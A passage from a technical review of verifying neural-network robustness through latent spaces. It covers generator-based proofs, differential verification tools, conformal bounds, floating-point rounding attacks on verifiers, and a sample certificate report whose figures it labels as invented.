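The proof covers only changes that the generator can produce. If its training images include no snow, the proof is unlikely to cover snow. If its pictures lack the fine texture of photographs, the proof doesn't show how f responds to that texture. A path between two traffic signs may also pass through a third sign, in which case a constant answer would be wrong. In the extreme case, a decoder that draws the same picture for every input makes f(d(z)) constant, so every proof succeeds for any f. The number of successful proofs is therefore hard to interpret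 without separate evidence about the generator.

Counterexamples depend much less on the generator than proofs do. A counterexample from the decoder-first method is an image, so an engineer can run f on it and ask people what it shows. If they recognise the scene and f gets it wrong, the failure is real, even if the decoder's other images are poor. Judging by these three methods, decoder-based verification is more convincing as a thorough search for failures than as a guarantee about real images.

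### Radii in a generator's latent space

Some certificates give a radius in a generator's latent space, which is easy to mistake for a pixel radius. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, report such radii for concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first predict named attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then choose the class from those attributes alone. They examine whether this two-step design makes the models more robust than a standard classifier.

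The researchers add Gaussian noise to a generator's latent vector z, generate an image from each noisy copy, and count the classifier's predictions as votes. The usual smoothing formula turns the votes into an ℓ2 radius around z. The table gives results for CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. For accuracy, an image counts as correct if the vote matches the answer both classifiers gave for the unperturbed generated image, and the mean radius includes only these correct images.

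| Noise σ | Standard: accuracy | Standard: latent radius | Concept model: accuracy | Concept model: latent radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 0.023 | 97.4% | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 0.075 | 84.9% | 0.067 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 0.103 | 77.2% | 0.092 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 0.126 | 57.1% | 0.118 |

The standard classifier has the larger radius at every noise level. Under deliberate attacks on the latent vector, the concept model was more accurate, at 23.5% compared with the standard classifier's 8% for an attack size of 0.03. When the attack changed the generator's attribute values instead, the concept model was slightly less accurate, at 41% compared with 44%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks shift the sensitivity without consistently reducing it.

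On RIVAL-10, a set of ten common classes, both models had 100% accuracy and a latent radius of about 0.74 at σ = 0.30. This tie is weak evidence that the models are equally robust, because their radii were about 2.46σ at every noise level, close to the limit of about 2.5σ that a unanimous vote of the 1,000 noisy copies could certify. With more copies, their radii might have differed.

These radii limit changes to the latent vector, not to pixels. The smoothed classifier takes a latent vector as input, so classifying a photograph requires first finding a latent vector for it. The units also depend on the generator, since rescaling its latent coordinates changes every radius without changing any image. The radii for birds and for RIVAL-10 come from different generators, so comparing 0.126 with 0.74 doesn't show which task is more robust.

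This pipeline has no encoder, so the earlier conversion, which divides a latent radius by an encoder's Lipschitz constant, can't be used. A Lipschitz constant M for the generator would show that every image covered by a latent radius R lies within MR of the original, but not that the proof covers every image within that distance. In the earlier four-pixel example, f gave the same class to every decoder image less than 0.4 from x, but a different class to an image 0.04 away that the decoder can't produce. Zhang and colleagues caution that their conclusions "do not replace standard pixel-space adversarial robustness evaluations".

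## Extending a proof to the original network or a physical system

Engineers can't always replace the original network f with the composite network h, for instance when f is already in service. A latent-space proof about h can still help verify f if the two networks give similar scores throughout the certified region. The same approach works for physical systems, where engineers verify a simple model and then allow for its differences from the real system.

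### How close f must be to h

Let S be the set of inputs within ε of x, and let fᵢ(y) and hᵢ(y) be the scores that the two networks give to class i at an input y. Suppose that

|fᵢ(y) − hᵢ(y)| ≤ η for every class i and every y in S,

and that h's winning class c beats every other class by more than 2η everywhere in S. Then f also chooses c throughout S, because for any other class j,

f_c(y) − f_j(y) ≥ (h_c(y) − η) − (h_j(y) + η) = h_c(y) − h_j(y) − 2η > 0.

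The factor of 2 accounts for f scoring the winning class up to η lower than h does and a competing class up to η higher at the same input. If h gives scores of 5 and 3 and η is 0.9, f's scores could be as close as 4.1 and 3.9. The condition uses h's smallest margin over S, so the verifier has to return a lower bound on the score gap as well as a verdict.

In the earlier four-pixel example, each network has a single score and chooses class A when it exceeds 1. The score is x₁ + x₂ for h and x₁ + x₂ + 10(x₁ − x₂) for f. The first two pixels of x are equal, so changes of up to ε can separate them by at most 2ε, and the two scores differ by at most 20ε. Meanwhile, h's score stays at least 0.8 − 2ε above the threshold. With one score and a fixed threshold, the margin has to exceed η rather than 2η, so f is robust if

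0.8 − 2ε > 20ε, which means ε < 0.8/22, or about 0.036.

The true radius of f is 0.04, so the drop from h's radius of 0.4 to 0.04 is unavoidable. The condition certifies a slightly smaller radius than 0.04 because it combines two worst cases that occur at different inputs. The score of h falls most when both pixels get darker, but the scores of f and h differ most when one pixel gets darker and the other gets brighter.

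### Why agreement on a test set does not supply η

The bound η has to hold at every input in S, so a test set, which contains only isolated inputs, cannot establish it. Suppose every test image in the four-pixel example has x₁ = x₂. Then f and h give identical scores on the test set, which suggests η = 0. Using that value would certify f at a radius of 0.4, ten times the true radius. Agreement between predicted classes is even weaker evidence, since two networks can choose the same class with very different scores.

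Developers who compress networks face the same problem. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) point out in *ReluDiff* that they usually rely only on tests to show that accuracy has not dropped, which can't prove that the compressed network behaves as expected on every input.

### Formal bounds on the difference

The tool ReluDiff proves such a bound for two networks with the same structure but different weights. Bounding each network separately and subtracting the ranges usually gives a result that is far too wide, as it did for the two equal neurons in the earlier example of over-approximation. Paulsen and colleagues report that ReluDiff took less than a second to prove that two identical networks give the same output, which an existing verifier could not prove within several hours.

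ReluDiff pairs each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other and tracks the difference between them:

1. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero.
2. At a linear layer, let the networks have weights W and W′ and incoming values v and v′. The new difference is W′v′ − Wv = W′(v′ − v) + (W′ − W)v, which tends to stay small if the weights are similar.
3. At a ReLU, the difference passes through unchanged if both neurons receive positive inputs and becomes zero if both receive negative ones. In the remaining cases, the program computes a range that contains every possible difference.
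4. If the final range is too wide, the program tests sample inputs for a violation. If it finds none, it splits the input region where this is most likely to tighten the bound, and starts again.

ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and activity recognition. No other tool in the comparison proved more than 413.

Its direct successor, *NeuroDiff* (2020), uses convex approximations to tighten the ranges. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) tracks the differences with zonotopes, the shapes described earlier for linear encoders. Its tool, VeryDiff, was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN. VeryDiff requires the two networks to have equal depth and works best when their weights are similar.

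Teuber and colleagues also study whether two networks always choose the same class, which would transfer a proof without any margin. They found that tracking differences does not help here, because even a tiny difference between the networks can change the class when the top two scores are nearly equal. They therefore propose a confidence-based property that difference bounds can help prove. If h gives its winning class a softmax probability of at least 90%, that class leads every other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2, in the underlying scores. The margin condition then holds for any η below 1.1, so the class stays the same.

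Researchers are still extending these methods. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) adapts VeryDiff to compare a network with a copy whose activation functions are polynomials. Two other 2026 papers, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, compare several runs of one network on different inputs, so they don't directly bound the difference between f and h.

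Some earlier work already uses a difference bound to transfer proofs from a small network to a large one. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) merge a network and its compressed version into one and compute how far apart their outputs can be. They use this bound to speed up verification of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) constructs smaller networks that deviate from the original by no more than a known amount.

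For latent-space certification, these tools work best with the built-in encoder, h(x) = f(d(e(x))). With PCA, the encoder and decoder together form a projection Π, and h is the same as f with each first-layer weight vector w replaced by Πw, apart from a constant when PCA subtracts the average image. The two networks therefore have the same depth and identical later layers. At a first-layer neuron, the difference between them can change by at most ε‖w − Πw‖₁ within S. This bound depends on w only through the part outside the PCA subspace, such as the factor of 10 in the four-pixel example. A latent network trained from scratch suits the tools less well because its weights need not resemble those of f.

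However, any formal bound on f − h requires analysing f on all n inputs, which compression was meant to avoid. Using h is worthwhile only if a verifier cannot handle f directly and f − h is easier to bound than f's own margin.

### Statistical bounds from samples

When f is too large for a formal bound, an engineer can estimate its difference from h by sampling. Conformal prediction turns the samples into a bound with a stated probability. The engineer draws k inputs independently from a fixed distribution, measures the difference between the networks at each, and sorts the results. The bound is the r-th smallest value, where

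r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

For a new input drawn from the same distribution, the difference is at most this bound with probability at least 1 − α, because the new difference is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the combined ranking. With 60 samples and α = 0.05, r is 58, so the bound ignores the two largest differences. The method doesn't require access to f's internals or assume anything about how the differences are distributed.

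The probability applies to a random input, so it offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the input. In the four-pixel example, suppose the pixel changes are uniformly random between −ε and ε. The scores of f and h then differ by less than about 15.5ε in 95% of cases, compared with 20ε in the worst case. Using 15.5ε in the margin condition gives f a radius of about 0.046, which is above its true radius of 0.04.

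The gap can widen as the number of pixels grows, for the same reason that random samples can badly underestimate an encoder's Lipschitz constant. Statistical bounds are therefore better suited to systems that encounter random conditions that match the sampled distribution.

### Small controllers that imitate an image-based one

In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to neural networks that control simulated physical systems from images: an inverted pendulum, a car that has to climb a hill, and a cart that balances a pole. The pendulum's controller, for example, receives a 64 × 64 image and the angular velocity. They want to determine whether the system will be inside a goal region after a fixed number of steps.

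The image-based controller stays in use, and the researchers train much smaller controllers only for the proof. These take the physical state, such as the pendulum's angle and velocity, as their input. SEVIN, described earlier, has to trust a decoder's images, whereas this method uses images from the system itself, paired with the true states. It has five steps:

1. **Train the small controllers.** Each has two layers of 20 neurons and learns to copy the image-based controller's commands. Training also limits its Lipschitz constant, because a smoother controller is easier to verify. When the two aims conflict, accuracy has priority.
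2. **Compute reachable sets.** A tool called POLAR calculates, for each time step, a set that contains every state the system can reach under the small controller.
3. **Bound the discrepancy.** The researchers simulate both controllers from 60 random starting states in each region and apply conformal prediction with α = 0.05. They measure either the largest distance between the two trajectories or the largest difference between the two controllers' commands.
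4. **Enlarge the reachable sets.** A trajectory bound widens each set directly. A command bound widens the range of possible commands at every step, so its effects accumulate over time.
5. **Refine.** If simulations succeed but verification fails, the program retrains the small controllers or splits the region so that each controller has less to imitate.

The researchers divided the starting states into small cells and ran ten simulations from each. They counted a cell as safe if all ten ended in the goal region. The table gives results for several small controllers per system and for a baseline that samples the image-based controller without computing reachable sets.

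| System | Safe cells verified: sampling only | Safe cells verified: trajectory bound | Safe cells verified: command bound | Verified cells that were safe: trajectory bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 99.85% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% | 97.93% |
| Cart and pole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% | 100.00% |

The trajectory bound verified the largest number of safe cells in every case, and nearly all the cells it verified were safe. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the pendulum's state before generating each image, the share of safe cells verified fell to 52.7%, but every verified cell was safe.

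The theorems are stronger than the samples support. According to Theorem 1, the enlarged sets contain every state that the image-based system can reach, with probability at least 95%. The proof invalidly extends the conformal bound, which covers the trajectory from one random start, to all starts at once. If 3% of starts led to very large deviations, a bound from 60 samples would fall below these deviations about 73% of the time. The enlarged sets could then miss the trajectories from those starts.

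Theorem 3 makes a similar claim about all the verified cells together. The pendulum has 64 regions, each with its own 95% bound. If we draw one random start from each region, the probability that all 64 stay within their bounds may be as low as 0.95^64, or about 4%. The table is consistent with this objection, since the trajectory method verified some unsafe cells for both the pendulum and the mountain car. The results are good evidence about a random start, but they don't establish that every start in the verified cells is safe.

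Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling weakens the guarantee of formal verification and suggest that formally comparing the two controllers might restore it.

### Verifying a dynamical system in latent space

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) uses an encoder in the analysis but leaves the real system unchanged. The method proves that trajectories satisfy specifications such as "reach the goal region without entering an unsafe region first". Unlike classification robustness, these specifications involve no class labels or perturbation radius.

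The main difficulty is that a latent point may not determine the next one. In an example from the paper, a state (x, y) moves to (x + y, 0.1x − y), and the encoder keeps only z = x + y. The next latent value is 1.1x, which z does not determine. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have z = 1, but the first moves to z = 1.1 and the second to z = 0. A sound analysis therefore has to account for every possible next latent value.

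This is why the result can apply to the original system with no encoder in front of it. Applying the same rule to the four-pixel classifier f would require checking every image that has the same latent point as x. One of those images is the adversarial example for f given earlier, so the proof would correctly fail.

Reed and colleagues build a finite model of the system, called an abstraction, in four steps:

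1. **Train the encoder.** Each latent coordinate is a convex function of the state, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Further restrictions are meant to ensure that the states sharing a latent point form one connected set.
2. **Map the regions.** The program encodes 500,000 samples from a region, takes the smallest convex set around them, and enlarges it slightly. A latent point counts as unsafe if any unsafe state might map to it, and as part of the goal only if no state outside the goal can map to it.
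3. **Learn the latent dynamics.** A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error bound with each prediction, predicts the next latent point. It receives the current latent point and an extra variable that stands for the information the encoder lost. Trying every value of that variable gives the full set of possible next points.
4. **Build the graph.** The program divides the latent space into cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever the system might make that move. It then checks the specification on every path through the graph.

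By the soundness theorem, if a state x in the system's domain has its latent point in a verified cell, then with confidence at least 1 − δ the real trajectory from x satisfies the specification. To see why, suppose the trajectory violates it. Encoding each of its states gives a path through the graph, because the graph includes every possible move. This path enters an unsafe cell if the trajectory enters an unsafe region, and never reaches the goal if the trajectory never does. The graph therefore contains a violating path from the starting cell, so the program would not have verified that cell.

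The experiments use a confidence of at least 99.99%, but this figure covers only the mapping of regions in step 2. The theorem also assumes that the Gaussian process is a suitable model of the dynamics and that its error bound is valid. That bound can depend on a Lipschitz constant estimated by sampling, and the estimate is not a proven upper limit.

The appendix's formula for enlarging the regions can also enlarge them too little. For example, an encoder that keeps two coordinates maps a 26-dimensional ball of radius 1 to a disc of radius 1. Of 500,000 uniform samples from the ball, the farthest typically lands only about 0.8 from the disc's centre, and the formula adds less than 0.001. The experiments may avoid this problem because the researchers use known physical relations between the state variables when they map regions.

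### Decoding the verified states

Running the encoder is enough to check whether a single state is verified, but describing all the verified states in the original coordinates is harder. The program decodes sample points from a verified cell, then adjusts each decoded state until the encoder maps it into the cell. The resulting states trace the outline of the cell's preimage.

Reed and colleagues describe this search as an exact convex optimization problem, but a convex encoder does not guarantee that the problem is convex. For example, with the encoder eˣ and the target 1, the distance |eˣ − 1| is 0.98 at x = −4, 0.86 at x = −2 and 0 at x = 0. If the distance were convex, it would be at most 0.49 at x = −2. The search may therefore miss some states, although running the encoder confirms any the search finds.

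The outline also assumes that the preimage is connected, which the conditions in the appendix proof don't guarantee. The function eˣ + e⁻ˣ + x meets those conditions, but it equals 2 at both 0 and about −0.93 and is lower in between. The soundness theorem still holds despite this error, since the learned model can enclose separate sets of next points in one larger set. But an outline drawn from samples could include states that don't belong to the verified cell.

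### What the case studies achieved

The table gives averages over five trials of each experiment.

| System | Latent volume verified | Time to build the abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dimensions to 2 | 99.999% | 495 s |
| 6 dimensions to 2, no obstacle | 100% | 1,817 s |
| 6 dimensions to 2, with an obstacle | 47% | 4,227 s |
| 26 dimensions to 2 | 48% | 6,239 s |

In the three-dimensional system, the state spirals towards the origin, and the goal is a small cube around it. With a model learned from data in the original three dimensions, the researchers could not prove that the system reaches the goal, because the slow-moving coordinates made it seem possible for the state to stay in one cell forever. The latent model avoided this problem by mixing slow and fast coordinates. With the exact equations, however, the researchers could verify every starting state without compression.

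Three of the system's six dimensions depend entirely on the third coordinate, so reducing it to two dimensions discards only one independent dimension. The reduction still saved a lot of computation. After 3,064 seconds, a coarse abstraction in all six dimensions had verified only states that were already in the goal. With an obstacle, the latent method verified about half of the latent space. It marked other cells as certain to violate the specification, but roughly 60% of simulated trajectories from those cells avoided the obstacle and reached the goal. A violation found in the latent space therefore doesn't prove that the real system violates the specification.

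In the largest case, a neural network steers a robot around obstacles using 24 distance readings and the direction to the goal. With fixed obstacles and a fixed goal, the robot's position in the plane determines all 26 inputs. The learned latent space looks like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. This is encouraging for systems in which a few physical variables determine many sensor readings, but it doesn't show that the method could compress 26 independent variables. The 48% is a share of latent volume, which may differ from the share of the robot's starting positions that the proof covers.

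## Checking a finished certificate

Suppose a reviewer receives an image classifier with the claim "robust within 0.015, proved in a latent space". Most of the mistakes described so far are detectable without repeating the proof. The reviewer can begin with four quick checks:

1. The encoder in the proof must be the one that the deployed system runs. To check this, run the same raw images through both and compare the latent points. If they differ by more than rounding error, the certificate covers a different network.
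2. Every radius needs a norm and a unit. A bare number is a sign of trouble. So is an ℓ∞ claim in which ε equals the latent radius, because the PCA divisor is almost always well above 1.
3. The encoder's Lipschitz constant must be a proven upper bound. The check fails if the figure comes from sampled points, CLEVER or a power method that stopped early. It also fails if any two inputs have latent points more than L times as far apart as the inputs. For PCA, the reviewer can add up the absolute weights again, over all n inputs.
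4. The verifier must have proved that g keeps its class on the whole latent set. "No counterexample found" and "time limit reached" are not proofs. The tool's name doesn't settle this either. The descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected for the 2025 contest show that one entrant, NNV, also offers a mode for larger networks with only probabilistic guarantees.

Preprocessing is a likely cause of failure in the first two checks. Subtracting the average image shifts the latent points without changing the distances between them, so if the deployed encoder skips the subtraction, the verifier has examined g around the wrong point. Scaling does change distances. If the developer divides pixel values by 0.25 before encoding and measures ε afterwards, a radius of 0.1 is only 0.025 in the original pixels. Clipping pixels to their valid range never moves an altered image further from a valid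 one, so adding it can't invalidate a certificate for a valid image. Removing clipping can invalidate the certificate if the proof relied on those limits.

### Attacking the composite network

The next test is to attack h in the full input space. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at x or at a random point nearby. It calculates how each pixel affects the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, then changes the pixels slightly to shrink that gap. If the total change exceeds the limit, PGD moves the image back to the nearest permitted one. It repeats these steps many times, usually from several starting points. The gradient has to pass through both g and the encoder, because an attack on g alone may find latent points that no permitted image produces.

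The certificate for x is wrong if h assigns another class to any valid image within ε of x. For a smoothed classifier, the reviewer should repeat the vote on that image with enough noisy copies to rule out chance. The deployed program must also reproduce the failure. The contest organisers apply a similar rule. In 2025, some tools reported network outputs that differed from those of the organisers' own software, so the organisers ignored the reported values and recalculated the outputs from the inputs.

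Failed attacks don't prove that a network is robust at an input, however many there are. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that accepting every input that survives an attack is complete, since no search can find an adversarial example that doesn't exist, but still unsound.

Even when the certificate is correct, the reviewer can raise the limit until an attack succeeds. The true radius then lies between ε and the size of that attack. In the first four-pixel example, the latent box gave a certificate of 0.2, while attacks succeed from 0.4 upwards, and the box accounts for the whole gap. A large gap can also come from a loose divisor, an imprecise verifier or a weak attack, so the reviewer should try a stronger attack and a tighter latent set before attributing the gap to any of them.

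### How rounding can break a proof

The proofs so far treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 when calculated from left to right, because the format can't store 2²⁴ + 1. Rounding errors in either the verifier's calculations or the network's own can make a certificate false.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They darkened a test image until a complete verifier, MIPVerify, could only just certify it. They then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to an error, and added tiny random changes until the class flipped. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of running the network, and the attack worked in 82 of 320 cases, most often with Winograd convolution, a fast method with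 larger rounding errors. The incomplete verifier CROWN avoided the problem because its bounds were loose enough. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard could also fool CROWN when they designed the network themselves.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered test images. They searched for a small change that altered the class, then ran the verifier with the exact size of that change as the radius. On an ordinary MNIST network, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the distances were rounded and some of the altered images may lie just outside the certified radius. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the distance for linear classifiers, the attack's highest success rate on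 MNIST fell from 23.24% to 0.16%.

Both attacks look for errors at the limit of what the verifier can certify. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested standard radii. The certifier in this study computes in exact arithmetic, and its developers formally verified its code. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) explains that this design rules out rounding errors in the certifier but leaves some other floating-point problems unsolved. Murray found false certificates only at ℓ2 radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii, a PGD attack on three normally trained networks found none among the test images.

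The result changed when Murray tampered with the MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel almost perfectly. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so the small differences that determine the class are partly lost. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of tampering, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

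Rounding is therefore a minor concern for an ordinary network from a trusted developer, but a serious one if a stranger supplied the weights. Claiming a slightly smaller radius does not reliably fix this. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers that they could still attack after subtracting 0.1 from the radius.

### What sound implementations do

A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding errors by using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and always rounds the ends outwards. With this change, Jin and colleagues' attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third in the 2025 contest, is also sound under floating-point arithmetic.

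The rounding in the network needs a separate bound. Murray's method certifies x if

score gap at x − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0 for every competing class.

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact score gap, E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε of x. The proof bounds how much the computed gap can change between x and an altered input. The computed and exact gaps differ by at most E₂ at the altered input and by at most E₁ at x, and the exact gaps at the two inputs differ by at most Lε. For example, with a computed gap of 5 at x, L = 10 and ε = 0.3, the certificate holds if E₁ + E₂ is less than 2.

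This check rejected every certificate that Murray's attacks had refuted. It took milliseconds per input and reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where the loss was larger but extra measurements before deployment recovered most of it. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the program is unverified. The method covers fully connected networks with ReLU or similar activations.

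A latent certificate needs a similar allowance for rounding in the encoder. By the standard error bound that Murray uses, a 32-bit sum of 784 products is wrong by at most about 0.000047 times the sum of their absolute values. For MNIST pixels between 0 and 1 and a component with an ℓ1 norm of 20, the error is at most 0.001. The engineer should extend the latent box by 0.001 on each side, and by another 0.001 if the program also calculated the box's centre in 32-bit arithmetic. At a latent radius of 0.3, this reduces the input radius by less than 1%. Rounding inside g needs a separate bound.

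The bound for sums holds for any order of addition, which matters because the order can vary between machines. Szász and colleagues gave an MNIST network a backdoor that depended on this order. On a graphics card, one version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time. All ten verifier set-ups in the study detected that backdoor, but none detected one that depended on the number format or another that depended on a rarer order of addition. The rarer order didn't occur in any of the eight environments Szász and colleagues tested.

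Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier needs to know the deployed system's number format, rounding rules and order of operations. Jia and Rinard similarly ask developers to state which implementations a proof covers. They also suggest restricting weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding to the nearest multiple removes small errors. For a reviewer, a certificate with no description of the arithmetic is a sign of failure.

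### Was the latent space needed?

A certificate for h can be sound even if working in the latent space didn't make the proof easier. The fair baseline for testing this is a current verifier run directly on h, with full-size inputs and the encoder as part of the network. Verifying f would not be a fair comparison, because f may be much less robust than h.

Verifying h directly can be easier than one would expect from the number of inputs. A linear encoder and the first layer of g combine into one weight matrix of rank at most k, so the neurons depend on at most k independent directions in the input. Putting the encoder in front of g also avoids the loss from latent boxes and adds no neurons for the verifier to split.

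Verifiers that split inputs have more to gain from compression, as does the decision-tree method of Nolte and colleagues, who concede that it does "not yet scale as efficiently as state-of-the-art neural network verifiers". They ran no other verifier on their networks, so their results don't show whether compression would help a stronger tool. α,β-CROWN, which won the contest in both 2025 and 2026, is the obvious one to try, but it could probably verify their MNIST networks without compression, since those have only about 50 neurons.

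The closest published comparison is Parameshwaran and Wang's work on driving controllers, where direct verification was slower but succeeded every time. But their two methods proved different properties, so the comparison doesn't settle the question for h. A reviewer should ask for both runs on the same images and machine, with the same time limit. If the direct run proves as many images robust in similar time, the latent step adds complexity without benefit. This test is less relevant to latent smoothing, which saves time by running the encoder only once per image.

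### A different meaning of "latent space"

Some verifiers use a latent space without compressing the input. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) represent a set of inputs as a zonotope, the projection (or "shadow") of a higher-dimensional cube that they call the latent space. Each layer of the network changes the projection but not the cube, so the same coordinates describe both the inputs and the possible outputs.

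The verifier discards inputs that are already known to be safe. In a two-input example, the first output is 1 + ½β₁ − ½β₂, where the cube coordinates β₁ and β₂ run from −1 to 1. An output is unsafe if it is 1.5 or more, which requires β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. Only one eighth of the input region satisfies this, so the verifier can discard the rest and calculate tighter bounds for what remains. It repeats this until nothing unsafe is left, splitting the region if necessary.

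This latent space typically has more dimensions than the input because the verifier adds a coordinate for each approximation error. The example has two inputs and three cube coordinates. The proof applies to the original network on full-size inputs, with no encoder to deploy or radius to convert. *Out of the Shadows*, presented at ICLR 2026, describes its method's performance as competitive with the top contest tools. CORA, which uses this refinement, came fourth in the 2025 contest and is another candidate for a reviewer's direct baseline.

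### A sample report

The report below is for one MNIST image and the network that classifies it. The figures are invented, but a real report should include every row.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network covered | h: a PCA encoder followed by g, which has two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons. No classifier without this encoder is covered. |
| Preprocessing | Pixels scaled to 0–1 and clipped to that range; average training image subtracted |
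| Latent dimension | 25, from 784 pixels |
| Certified claim | h gives this image the class "7", which is correct, and keeps it for every change of ℓ∞ size up to ε = 0.015 (3.8 of 255 grey steps). |
| Latent proof | g keeps its class within ℓ∞ distance 0.333 of the latent point. |
| Conversion | 0.015 × 22 = 0.33, plus 0.003 for rounding in the encoder. The divisor 22 is an upper bound calculated from all 784 weights of each component. |
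| Clean accuracy | 96.8% of 10,000 test images |
| Certified accuracy | 81.2% at ℓ∞ radius 0.015, with a limit of 100 seconds per image |
| Attack test | 88.5% accuracy under a PGD attack on h at the same radius. The smallest successful attack on this image had ℓ∞ size 0.041. |
| Direct baseline | The same verifier run on h certified 82.9%, but took four times as long. |
| Confidence level | Not statistical. A smoothed network would need an entry such as "99.9% per image, from 100,000 noisy copies". |
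| Arithmetic | 32-bit, rounding to nearest. Rounding inside g has no proven bound. |
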